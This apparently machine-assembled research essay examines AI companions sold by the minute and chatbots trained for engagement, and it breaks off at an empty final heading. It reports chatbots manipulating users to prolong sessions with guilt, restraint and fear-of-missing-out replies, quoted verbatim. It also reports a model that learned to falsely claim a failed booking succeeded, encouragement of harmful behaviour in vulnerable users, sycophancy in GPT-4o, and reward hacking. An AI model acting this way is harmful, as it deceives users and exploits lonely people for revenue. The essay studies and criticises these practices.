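British premium-rate rules extend beyond telephone conversations. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Phone-paid Services Authority* (2024), people can now charge apps and streaming subscriptions to their phone bills. An AI companion sold this way could fall under Ofcom's order, while the American 900-number rule would not cover it. But the £40 limit might not apply, because a user talking to a chatbot is arguably the only person on the call. Ofcom's draft defines a call as a connection that allows speech between "two or more persons", and Ofcom's final definition of live entertainment requires at least two people on the call.

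The German time limit depends on the telephone number and the method of billing, so it would end a call to a chatbot on a premium-rate number after an hour, as it would a call to a human worker. Section 122 also applies the rules to arrangements designed to evade them, which could help against sellers who move to other numbers, as many American sellers did. It would be harder to apply to an app that has no telephone number and charges a credit card.

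## AI companions sold by the minute since 2023

CarynAI, the best-known AI companion sold by the minute, ran on the messaging app Telegram rather than a phone line. Users sent typed or recorded messages and got answers in an imitation of the voice of Caryn Marjorie, an influencer with 1.8 million followers on Snapchat. Forever Voices, a company with about ten employees, launched it in May 2023 at $1 a minute. The company had already sold conversations with imitations of Steve Jobs, Taylor Swift and Donald Trump.

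Sternlicht (2023) reports in *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology* that the developers of Marjorie's AI companion analysed 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos to capture her speech and personality, and combined the result with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Marjorie said the product could "cure loneliness".

### CarynAI's first week

Marjorie's business manager gave Sternlicht an income statement showing revenue of $71,610 for the first week of paid testing. At a dollar a minute, that is about 1,190 hours of talk. The more than 1,000 users bought an average of at most about 72 minutes each, or about ten minutes a day. It is unclear how Forever Voices counted minutes when users and the chatbot exchanged messages, so the hours of actual speech may have been fewer.

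Sternlicht also reported that users spent between ten minutes and several hours a day with the chatbot. Only a few can have talked for several hours a day, because someone who talked for three hours a day would have paid $1,260 in the week, and 56 such people would have accounted for nearly all the revenue.

Marjorie hoped to earn $5 million a month from 20,000 regular users. That is $250 each, or a little over eight minutes a day at $1 a minute. Her plan therefore did not require very long conversations, but it did require users to keep paying far more each month than companion apps usually charge for a subscription.

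Publicity soon brought in many more users. In a follow-up, *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users* (2023), Sternlicht reports the manager's claim that 8,000 people had paid for at least ten minutes each within 48 hours. Forever Voices stopped accepting new customers, then let in 500 a day. The daily cap did not limit how long each customer could talk.

### A limit nobody tested

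John Meyer, the head of Forever Voices, had no firm plan for overuse when Sternlicht first asked him. He said the company "might" begin subtly training the chatbot to slow down a little once someone reached two hours a day, which would cost the user $120.

A few days later, *An influencer's AI clone will be your girlfriend for $1 a minute* (Lorenz, 2023) gave a different account in the Washington Post. It reported that Forever Voices had programmed CarynAI to wind down a conversation after about an hour and encourage the user to resume it later. There was no hard limit, and the manager said some users were talking for hours a day. Either the company added the feature that week or its staff described their plans inconsistently.

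If the wind-down worked as Lorenz describes, it is evidence that the company was not deliberately prolonging conversations, because the wind-down gave up immediate income. The invitation to return would have recovered some of that income later. An hour of CarynAI cost $60, about what the average Miss Cleo caller paid, so the feature would have done nothing for a user who couldn't afford half an hour. Neither article describes an hour-long conversation, which would have tested the feature.

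A test would have been worthwhile, because another of the product's supposed limits failed when tested. Marjorie told Sternlicht that CarynAI did not engage with sexual advances. When Sternlicht made some, the chatbot responded with detailed sexual scenarios, though it did not start the subject. Marjorie and the developers then said the chatbot's sexual language had surprised them. Sternlicht was not sure whether to believe them. Their surprise is harder to believe because, according to her first article, Meyer already hoped to make companions based on adult film stars.

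The Conversation's *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans mind-blowing sexual experiences* went further than Sternlicht. It reported that CarynAI brought up sex first in the researchers' own conversations with it and offered itself as an eager partner. This could easily have kept some users paying for longer. But the researchers did not measure the length of conversations with and without sexual talk, and a chatbot told to act as a girlfriend might behave this way even if nobody meant to prolong the session.

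Chat logs may once have provided better evidence. Marjorie later recalled reading some that frightened her. Such logs could show what the chatbot wrote when a user said good night or when the hour was up, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of them.

### How CarynAI ended

CarynAI stopped working on 23 October 2023, shortly after Meyer's arrest for allegedly trying to set fire to his own apartment. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reports that people who had paid for the service were distraught. Forever Voices' chatbots of other influencers and performers, including Amouranth and Brandi Love, also stopped working, according to PC Gamer's *A stable of AI chatbots imitating influencers for erotic roleplay*. Anyone who had paid in advance risked paying for conversations they never had, unlike callers to 900 numbers, who paid afterward.

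Marjorie stopped working with Forever Voices and sold the rights to her digital version to BanterAI, a start-up offering "AI phone calls" with influencers. BanterAI's version was meant to be friendly rather than romantic, but its replies still became sexual when users steered it that way. Marjorie closed it in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. By her account, the reason was what the chatbot said, and neither the price nor the length of the conversations seems to have been a factor.

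### An AI Jesus at $1.99 a minute

Just Like Me, a company in Southern California, sells video and voice calls with what it calls AI twins. Some imitate living people, such as the commentator Candace Owens, and others are stock characters, such as a life coach called Bella. The best known is an avatar of Jesus, which the company says it trained on the King James Bible and on sermons by preachers it has not named.

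The Associated Press' *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026) reported in April that a call with the AI Jesus avatar cost $1.99 a minute. A $49.99 package gave users 45 minutes a month, or $1.11 a minute if they used them all. The package was cheaper only for users who talked for more than 25 minutes a month. A user who bought it and made only one ten-minute call that month would have paid $5 a minute.

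*What If People Treat 'Jesus AI' Like the Real Jesus?*, an article on ChurchLeaders, a news site for pastors, reports a different price. Its reporter chose a three-day free trial that would become a $39.95 monthly subscription, and the company also charged her $24.75 for a 24-minute video call. That is $1.03 a minute, but the company may have rounded the call up to 25 minutes and charged 99 cents a minute, which comes to exactly $24.75. At $1.99 a minute, 24 minutes would have cost $47.76, nearly as much as the monthly package.

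A charge of $24.75 during a free trial resembles the "free readings" of the psychic lines. However, the reporter does not complain of a hidden price, and she may well have seen the rate before she started the call. Judging whether the company hid the price would require seeing the screens a new customer passes through before the first call.

### Attachment and the stated purpose

Chris Breed, the chief executive, told the Associated Press that users feel "a little accountable to the AI" and added, "They're your friend. You've made an attachment." In its launch announcement, Just Like Me (2025) similarly promises "meaningful connection, guidance, and support" and a "growing relationship" with a twin that remembers earlier conversations. Jeffrey Tinsley, the founder, told ChurchLeaders that the company aimed to make people feel "less alone", and that the avatar was a starting point for connection,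 not a replacement for real spiritual relationships.

A lonely person may well benefit from an attachment to an AI companion. Feeling accountable to it is more worrying when the user pays by the minute, because someone who thinks she owes the companion something will find it harder to hang up. Breed's remark shows that he knows users become attached, but not that his company trained the avatar to exploit this.

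If the avatar is a starting point, as Tinsley describes it, many customers should need it less as they find a church or friends, and their monthly minutes should fall. The company could publish those figures so that others can check, but a fall would also mean less income from each customer.

Others earn from the calls too. The launch announcement offers the people behind the twins "a share of revenue from every interaction", so a therapist or author with a twin would presumably earn more when customers used it more. A Baptist News Global opinion article says churches that refer members can receive 25% of the profits. A pastor can encourage members to go back to the avatar, and they are likely to trust that advice, though the church does not control what the avatar says.

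### Pauses, questions and upgrades

The same article describes a promotional video in which a man tells the avatar that he is having a hard time. After a few seconds of processing, the avatar offers comfort from the Gospel of John and asks what small step he could take to bring peace into his day. The question invites another paid reply, though a human pastor might ask the same thing so early in a conversation.

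Customers also pay for processing time. If the avatar takes three seconds before each of four replies in a minute, about 40 cents of the $1.99 charged for that minute pays for silence. The psychic readers allegedly spoke slowly on purpose, while this delay probably comes from the time it takes to generate speech and a moving face. But a seller that bills by the minute loses revenue when it makes replies faster, unless faster replies make people talk more.

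The Associated Press article also describes a chatbot in another product selling something directly. Graham Martin, a podcast host, was using an app called Text With Jesus when its AI Jesus began encouraging him to upgrade to a premium version. Martin, an atheist, was alarmed at what this might do to believers. A sales pitch from a religious figure may be very persuasive, but this example doesn't show whether chatbots prolong conversations.

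The avatar was probably still available in late 2026. On 28 October, Coyne (2026) mentioned in *Jesus 'n' Mo 'n' AI*, a blog post about a cartoon, that people could also talk to avatars of Charlie Kirk and Santa Claus, and he complained that two dollars a minute was expensive. He took the price from the April article, so his post is poor evidence that the company still charged it.

### Tokens and bundles in 2026

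Most voice companions on sale in 2026 are much cheaper than this, and many sell minutes as part of a bundle or through their own currency. Candy AI, which offers romantic and sexual chatbots, combines a subscription with tokens. According to RoboRhythms' *Candy AI Pricing Review With Every Tier and the Real Token Cost*, the $12.99 subscription includes unlimited typed messages and 100 tokens a month. A voice call uses about three tokens a minute, so the allowance covers about 33 minutes. This pricing follows the seller's costs fairly closely, since typed replies cost very little to generate and speech costs more.

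Extra tokens cost up to 10 cents each, or about 30 cents for a minute of talk. Another RoboRhythms review lists packs ranging from 100 tokens for $9.99 to 3,750 tokens for $299.99. The largest pack brings the price down to 24 cents a minute, but the customer has to buy almost 21 hours of calls at once. The charge appears on bank statements as "Everai", which protects the customer's privacy but makes the charge harder to recognise. In 1991 the FTC's staff found the same problem with telephone bills that did not name the seller.

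Under its terms, Bestie, an app that sells calls in minutes, measures each call by the second and rounds the total up to the next 30 seconds when the session ends. A call of four minutes and five seconds therefore uses four and a half minutes, where a 900 number could have charged for five. Minutes included in the subscription expire at the end of each month, and extra minutes expire after a year. A user with 20 minutes left on the last day of the month has a reason to talk even if she doesn't otherwise want to, although Bestie saves money if she lets the minutes expire.

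Other sellers charge a flat fee for similar products. *Call Me*, an app that offers an "AI friend", costs $34.99 a month or $149.99 a year, according to its App Store listing. The monthly plan costs about as much as 18 minutes with the AI Jesus at the April rate. If a minute of voice costs the seller 5 cents, a customer on the yearly plan, who pays $12.50 a month, becomes unprofitable once she talks for more than about eight minutes a day. Marjorie hoped to sell roughly that much talk for $250 a month.

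AI imitations of influencers have also outlasted CarynAI, with different pricing. In October 2026 the OnlyFans performer Lily Phillips launched an AI twin at $9.99 that offers chats, pictures, videos and live calls, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026). Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, had relied on subscriptions but has moved some way towards charging for use, though not by the minute. eesel AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026* describes a currency called Charms, still in testing, which users spend on features that the free version no longer includes.

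### Refunds and limits

| Seller | Price of a minute | Known limits on time or spending | Known refund terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarynAI (2023) | $1.00 | Reported wind-down after about an hour, no hard limit | None |
| Just Like Me (April 2026) | $1.99, or $1.11 in a fully used package | 45 minutes a month in the package | None |
| Candy AI | $0.24–0.30 | Calls use up tokens | Within 24 hours, if the customer has used no more than 20 tokens |
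| Bestie | Shown in the app | Calls use up minutes bought in advance | Customer applies to Apple |

No seller in the table is known to show users a running total in money during a call, or to cap what they can spend in a day or month. Credit bought in advance works as a weak cap, because a user who runs out has to decide whether to buy more. This resembles the British rule that stops charges at £30 unless the caller agrees to continue. With prepaid credit, however, the seller chooses the amount and may sell 21 hours at a time.

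Chargeback's *The Ultimate Step by Step Guide to Cancelling a candy Subscription* describes Candy AI's refund terms. The twenty-token limit on refunds covers less than seven minutes of calls, so it protects someone who dislikes the product at once but not someone who regrets a long night of talking. Bestie leaves refunds to Apple, which processes the payments, so customers can complain to someone other than the seller, as callers to 900 numbers could complain to the telephone company. The *Terms of Service* of Reset ME, an AI wellness tool that also sells minutes, forbid customers to abuse its refund policy through repeated purchases.

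### Astrology by the minute in India

Indian astrology apps are the closest current equivalent of the psychic lines. Business Today's *From Stars to Start-ups* explains that these apps mostly charge by the minute for talking to a human astrologer. The usual rate is 12 to 15 rupees, roughly 15 US cents, and celebrity astrologers charge 200 rupees or more. An ordinary human astrologer in India costs less than a tenth as much per minute as the AI Jesus in the United States, even though the human has to be paid. Prices evidently depend much more on what customers will pay than on what a minute costs to provide.

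Astrotalk, the market leader, had more than 20,000 active astrologers and revenue of 11.76 billion rupees in the 2025 financial year, according to Open Magazine's *Kundli Meets Code*. Astrology companies told Business Today that much of their revenue comes from repeat customers and that returning users spend up to three times more each month. This pattern could reflect satisfied customers or anxious ones who cannot stop asking. Anirudh Damani, whose fund backs the astrology company InstaAstro, spoke approvingly of "habit-forming apps, especially for younger users".

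Some of the astrologers are now chatbots. AstroSage introduced AI astrologers in 2024, and AstroSure.ai has no human astrologers. Its founder describes its chatbot, Agastyaa, as a companion that offers support whenever users need it. A company with both human and AI astrologers could charge the same rate for both and compare how long customers with similar questions talk to each. If customers talked much longer to one kind, the company could read the transcripts to find out why.

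Open Magazine reported in August 2026 that InstaAstro, which had raised $12 million, planned to use AI to analyse customers' emotions and tell its human astrologers what mood a customer was in when asking a question. The company says it has more than 5,000 astrologers. The magazine warned that a system able to detect vulnerability needs careful control when the company using it earns money from longer consultations, rituals and recommended products.

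This warning concerns a plan, and there is no evidence yet that InstaAstro has prolonged any calls this way. An astrologer who learns that a customer is frightened could reassure her in five minutes, or could claim to see another troublesome planet and keep her on the line for thirty. InstaAstro also sells rituals and spiritual goods, so the most profitable response might be a short call followed by an expensive remedy, which a limit on call length would not prevent.

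The company could test the software's effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its astrologers. If the software helps them understand people, customers should get their answers sooner, or at least leave more satisfied after calls of the same length. If astrologers use it to keep worried customers talking, calls should lengthen most among customers the software rates as distressed.

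## Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Psychics on the Miss Cleo lines had to keep up their average call length, but a chatbot doesn't, so its replies will stay the same if the company raises its price from $1 to $2 a minute. The price affects the conversation only if someone at the company changes the chatbot in response, or sets up a process that does so automatically.

### From a revenue goal to a reply

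A company can act on this incentive most directly by training the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies to a message, software scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the score depends on whether users kept talking, the chatbot will gradually produce more replies that keep them talking, even if the engineers don't know in advance what those replies look like.

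A company can also write instructions for the persona, which the model receives with every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. An instruction to end each reply with a question would probably lengthen many conversations, and it takes a minute to add. An investigator could easily understand such instructions, just as they could the scripts psychic lines gave their psychics.

Live tests, or A/B tests, can lead to longer conversations even if nobody intends it. The company randomly assigns users to different versions of the chatbot and keeps the version that does best on some measure. If that measure is minutes of use, a version that discourages users from leaving may beat one that lets them leave easily, and the company may never find out why it won.

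*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrote the instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, after analysing recent conversations. The developers tested the new versions on users for about 48 hours and kept whichever brought the most people back the next day. A new version won in seven of eight rounds. Compounding the winning margins gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but this is too high, because a winner's lead in a short test is often partly due to chance. Separate usage records show a rise of 13.7%. Users may return because the chatbot helped them or because they have come to depend on it, and both count as success under this measure.

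### How Chai measured a conversation

The clearest published case of training chatbots for longer conversations comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make these chatbots more engaging so that more users would return.

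Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day and offered a premium service without that limit. Although the company did not charge by the minute, it still had some interest in conversations that ran past the limit, as it would have if it sold prepaid credit.

The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per conversation. Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones can distort the average. Of the 531,044 conversations on the app on 25 October 2022, half lasted ten messages or fewer, but about 6,400 ran past 500 messages and about 530 ran past 5,000.

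This made the average steadier, but it left out the heaviest users, who matter most if the worry is overuse. It also meant that if a more engaging chatbot stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation would drop out of the count and the average would fall.

### Labelling replies automatically

Irvine and colleagues labeled Chai's chatbot replies as engaging or unengaging based on what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies before the user left counted as unengaging. Chai could have paid people to read conversations and mark the engaging replies, but this is slow and expensive.

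Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies and the user then leaves. With K = 2, the labels are:

| Reply | User messages that followed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 or more | 1 (engaging) |
| 9 | 1 | 0 (unengaging) |
| 10 | 0 | 0 (unengaging) |

The user may have left because replies 9 and 10 were dull, because her bus arrived, or because reply 9 solved her problem and reply 10 wished her luck. Over millions of conversations, interruptions like the bus should matter little, since they follow good and bad replies alike. But helpful answers and kind farewells regularly come just before the end, so the labels count against a chatbot that settles the user's question, much as a minimum call average counted against a psychic who answered in four minutes.

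Chai's dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, so a ten-reply conversation appeared ten times. Irvine and colleagues used up to 24 million of these examples to train a reward model, which scores possible replies. In most tests, this model was a small version of the language model GPT-2. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply should be labeled 1.

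### Choosing one reply out of four

The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels. Irvine and colleagues found that training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. They used the reward model to select replies rather than to retrain the chatbot. In this method, called best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. N was usually four.

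Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped answering her calls. The chatbot might produce these four replies, with invented scores:

| Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's nothing." | 0.49 |
| "That sounds really hard." | 0.58 |
| "Write her a short letter and give her a week." | 0.64 |
| "Did something happen the last time you spoke?" | 0.81 |

The user sees the question, which invites another message, rather than the advice to write a letter, which may have been more useful but could have ended the conversation.

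Raising N from four to sixteen increased conversation length by about another 14%, but it quadrupled the computing needed to write replies. It can also slow the chatbot's replies, which shortens conversations. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, mean conversation length fell by 3%, and when they delayed them by two seconds, it fell by 6%.

A per-minute seller might still profit from the delay. If a customer exchanges a message with the chatbot every 15 seconds, an extra second makes each exchange about 7% longer. Even if she sends 3% fewer messages, the session lasts about 3.5% longer and costs her about 3.5% more. But Chai's users were typing, and customers may tolerate silence less during a voice call, such as one with the AI Jesus.

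### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with a reward model, and usually compared conversation lengths over the next twelve hours. When a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test with new users in groups of at least 10,000. Each group kept its assigned system for thirty days so the researchers could see who came back.

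The paper's abstract reports that conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The 70% figure deserves some caution. The largest rise in length in the detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. A few results also appear as "X%", apparently never filled in. The detailed results do support the 30% figure for retention, which is a relative increase. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30 anyway, about 13% would have come back with the improved system.

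Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the model's size added about 5 points. The gains from more data had not levelled off at 24 million examples. Since every conversation provides free labels, a companion company with more users can train a better reward model at little extra cost.

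Chai's app also had a button for requesting a different reply. Irvine and colleagues trained other reward models to favour replies that users had not asked to replace. One trained on 12 million examples increased conversation length by 20.6%, compared with 50.9% for a reward model trained on whether the conversation continued.

The retry labels look better in the thirty-day test, which compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

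| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance. The first row is clearly lower. Selecting for longer conversations was therefore not the best way to bring people back, and which reward model a company should prefer depends partly on how it charges.

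On the first day, a per-minute seller would earn most from the model that predicts whether the user keeps talking. By day 30, after accounting for changes in conversation length and retention, that model would produce about 39% more talk than the plain chatbot, and the combined model, which also predicts retries, would produce about 52% more. These estimates assume that returning users start equally many conversations with each chatbot. A per-minute seller would therefore earn more from the combined model if it can wait a month, but more from the first model if its customers rarely return. A subscription seller with high voice costs might prefer the retry model, which kept many more users with hardly any extra talk.

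Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users felt better or worse, spent more money, or stayed up later than they wanted to. They also did not analyse what the winning replies had in common, which might have been better writing, more questions or more sexual content. Chai released the conversations and labels, so other researchers could investigate this, for example by checking how the reward model scores a plain "good night".

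### Whether the replies are simply better

CHAI's defence is that people stay because the chatbot is better to talk to. In *Applied Research*, the company says monetisation and engagement rise only when it improves its AI. In a blog post about the experiment, it similarly treats better user experience, engagement and retention as results of the same improvements.

The experiment gives this defence some support. The reward model that predicted whether users would keep talking also reduced requests for a different reply by 8.7%, slightly more than the reward model trained on those requests did. Users presumably liked the replies better. They were also more likely to still be using the chatbot a month later, which is hard to explain if the replies had only tricked them into prolonging a single conversation.

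Chai sometimes asked users to rate a reply from one to four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies increased conversation length by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One would expect a larger effect if people stayed because the replies were excellent, although 84% of rated replies already had four stars, so a top rating did little to distinguish the outstanding ones.

Users' sincere approval of a reply may be a poor guide to whether it was good for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small Llama 3 model to earn a thumbs-up and avoid a thumbs-down from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking software failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them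 the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded it for doing so, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about them and encouraged the behaviour, while it gave the others sensible advice. A company that checked average satisfaction or a few random conversations could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These remedies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

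The experiment used language models as users and settings where the researchers expected problems, so it cannot show how often real companions behave this way. It also rewarded the chatbot for users' approval rather than for long conversations. But it does show that training on user feedback can harm a small group of users while most see nothing wrong.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

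OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because users in the live test seemed to like it.

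Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back any model that behaved badly, even if live tests looked good.

OpenAI's flattering update is a strong counterexample to the idea that whatever users prefer in a test must be better for them. It is weaker evidence about prolonged conversations, because OpenAI did not report whether people talked longer to the flattering version, and the thumbs-up signal was only one of several changes. The flattery was also obvious enough that OpenAI reversed the update within days. People might not notice a companion becoming slightly harder to leave with each update.

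### Meta's engagement targets

Meta has described its training for engagement in more detail than most companies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They write that they optimised these models "directly for product engagement metrics". The two metrics were breadth (how regularly people used the characters during a week) and depth (how much those people used them). In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

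Meta's team also trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. The team concluded that training the chatbot directly on this prediction, or on a prediction of thumbs-up ratings, was unsafe because the chatbot could learn tricks that raised the score. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good-night wishes are common, so training on thumbs-up would encourage flattery. The team used both predictions only to help select training examples. Its main reward came from paid reviewers' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging.

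A reward model scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The chatbot had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues decided that later versions should stay below 65% on this comparison.

This partly supports Chai's defence, since real users did not stay for replies that merely satisfied a reward model. But a live test catches only tricks that fail to hold people's attention. If a version kept lonely users talking half the night, depth would rise and the test would count that as an improvement. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) addresses this gap by testing whether people who stay after a goodbye do so from enjoyment or from curiosity, guilt or anger.

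### What companion makers say they optimise

Chai now describes its target mainly as retention. Its news page, *AI Post Training*, presents a talk by one of the company's researchers about "optimizing for user retention". According to the page, Chai has also increased the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning tenfold. This training changes the chatbot itself, which Irvine and colleagues had left for later. Chai applied it to a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the GPT-J model of 2023.

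The company still advertises heavy use. In a June 2025 press release carried by WFMJ, an Ohio television station, it said its users had 30% more sessions than ChatGPT's mobile users. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), another company release, calls Chai "the most engaging social AI" and reports revenue of over $100 million a year. It also says Chai wants to protect its customers' long-term wellbeing, and describes new safeguards and attempts by staff to bypass them. But it gives no measure of wellbeing, so readers cannot tell what Chai would do if a change improved retention but left users lonelier.

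Kotoko AI, which makes a companion game called Bside, also judges its product by how many people return. Zhu, a co-founder, reports in *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* that about 60% of new users came back the next day and about 25% after a week, compared with roughly 26% and 11–13% for mobile apps generally. The Bside figures are the company's own.

A companion company can fail even if it is popular. Character.AI attracted millions of users and was once worth more than a billion dollars. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reports that it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, two years after a mother sued it over her son's suicide.

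The sellers with the most direct financial interest in longer conversations have disclosed less about their training. Neither Forever Voices, which ran CarynAI, nor Just Like Me appears to have published the reward signals it used in training or the measures it used to choose between versions.

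## What companion apps do when users say goodbye, and whether longer use helps them

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examines how popular companion apps reply when users say goodbye and whether those replies keep them talking.

In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of real users said goodbye before leaving. The rest presumably closed the app without a goodbye, so no reply to one could have delayed them. Users were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations, so manipulative replies mostly reach people who have already talked for a while.

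### The audit of 1,200 farewells

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 farewell exchanges from each of six apps. A GPT language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list and recorded the reply. Two people independently sorted the replies into six tactics, and the researchers analyzed only the replies that both had sorted the same way.

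| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that her leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something she will get if she stays | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding her back, or refuses to let her go | 13% |
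| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if she had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The apps differed widely:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The original abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells". The apps were real, but no person was trying to leave. The most common tactic was premature exit, a remark that the user was leaving early, and the conversations were so short that this was often true. Without the replies that used it, the rate for the five apps other than Flourish falls from 37% to about 25%, which is still a high rate of guilt, pressure and restraint after only four exchanges.

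The 37% in the abstract is the average for those five apps. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative. Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) also gives just over 37%, but some press reports give 43%, including a reprint of an article by Tangermann, *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*. The higher number probably comes from an earlier calculation, since the paper's closing discussion still describes the rate as "nearly half". Averaging only PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI gives 43.4%, so an earlier draft may have left out Chai. A picture caption in Tangermann's article misreports the finding as almost half of the *apps*, when five of the six produced manipulative replies.

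### Testing the replies on people

The audit could not show whether such replies work, so De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with American adults. The abstract gives 3,300 participants, though the final samples add up to 3,458. Only the second and third samples were nationally representative.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or a line based on one of five tactics from the audit, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In the third experiment, 1,137 other people read a two-line exchange with a fictional company's chatbot and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

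| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the kind farewell did. The best-known result, a rise of "up to 14x", refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say. The multiple is so large partly because people who received the kind farewell wrote almost nothing. The line added 82 seconds to the conversation.

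Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative line, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Everyone who answered the fear-of-missing-out line showed curiosity, typically by asking what the "one more thing" was. Lines that tried to restrain the user drew the most hostile answers, including "Are you threatening me?"

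Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may partly have been making sense of what they had already done.

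The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence on enjoyment. It compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a neutral farewell after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after the shorter conversation, so its effect doesn't depend on an established relationship. But a 15-minute conversation with an unfamiliar companion is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same one every night for a year, and guilt might affect that person much more.

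A larger weakness of the experiments is that no group received a friendly and honest question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening. Jessie's kind farewell closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative lines invited an answer. An honest question would probably also have drawn replies, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of not saying goodbye. Participants were also leaving because the software told them to, and some may have stayed to see what Jessie would write because they had nothing better to do.

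### What clinging costs the company

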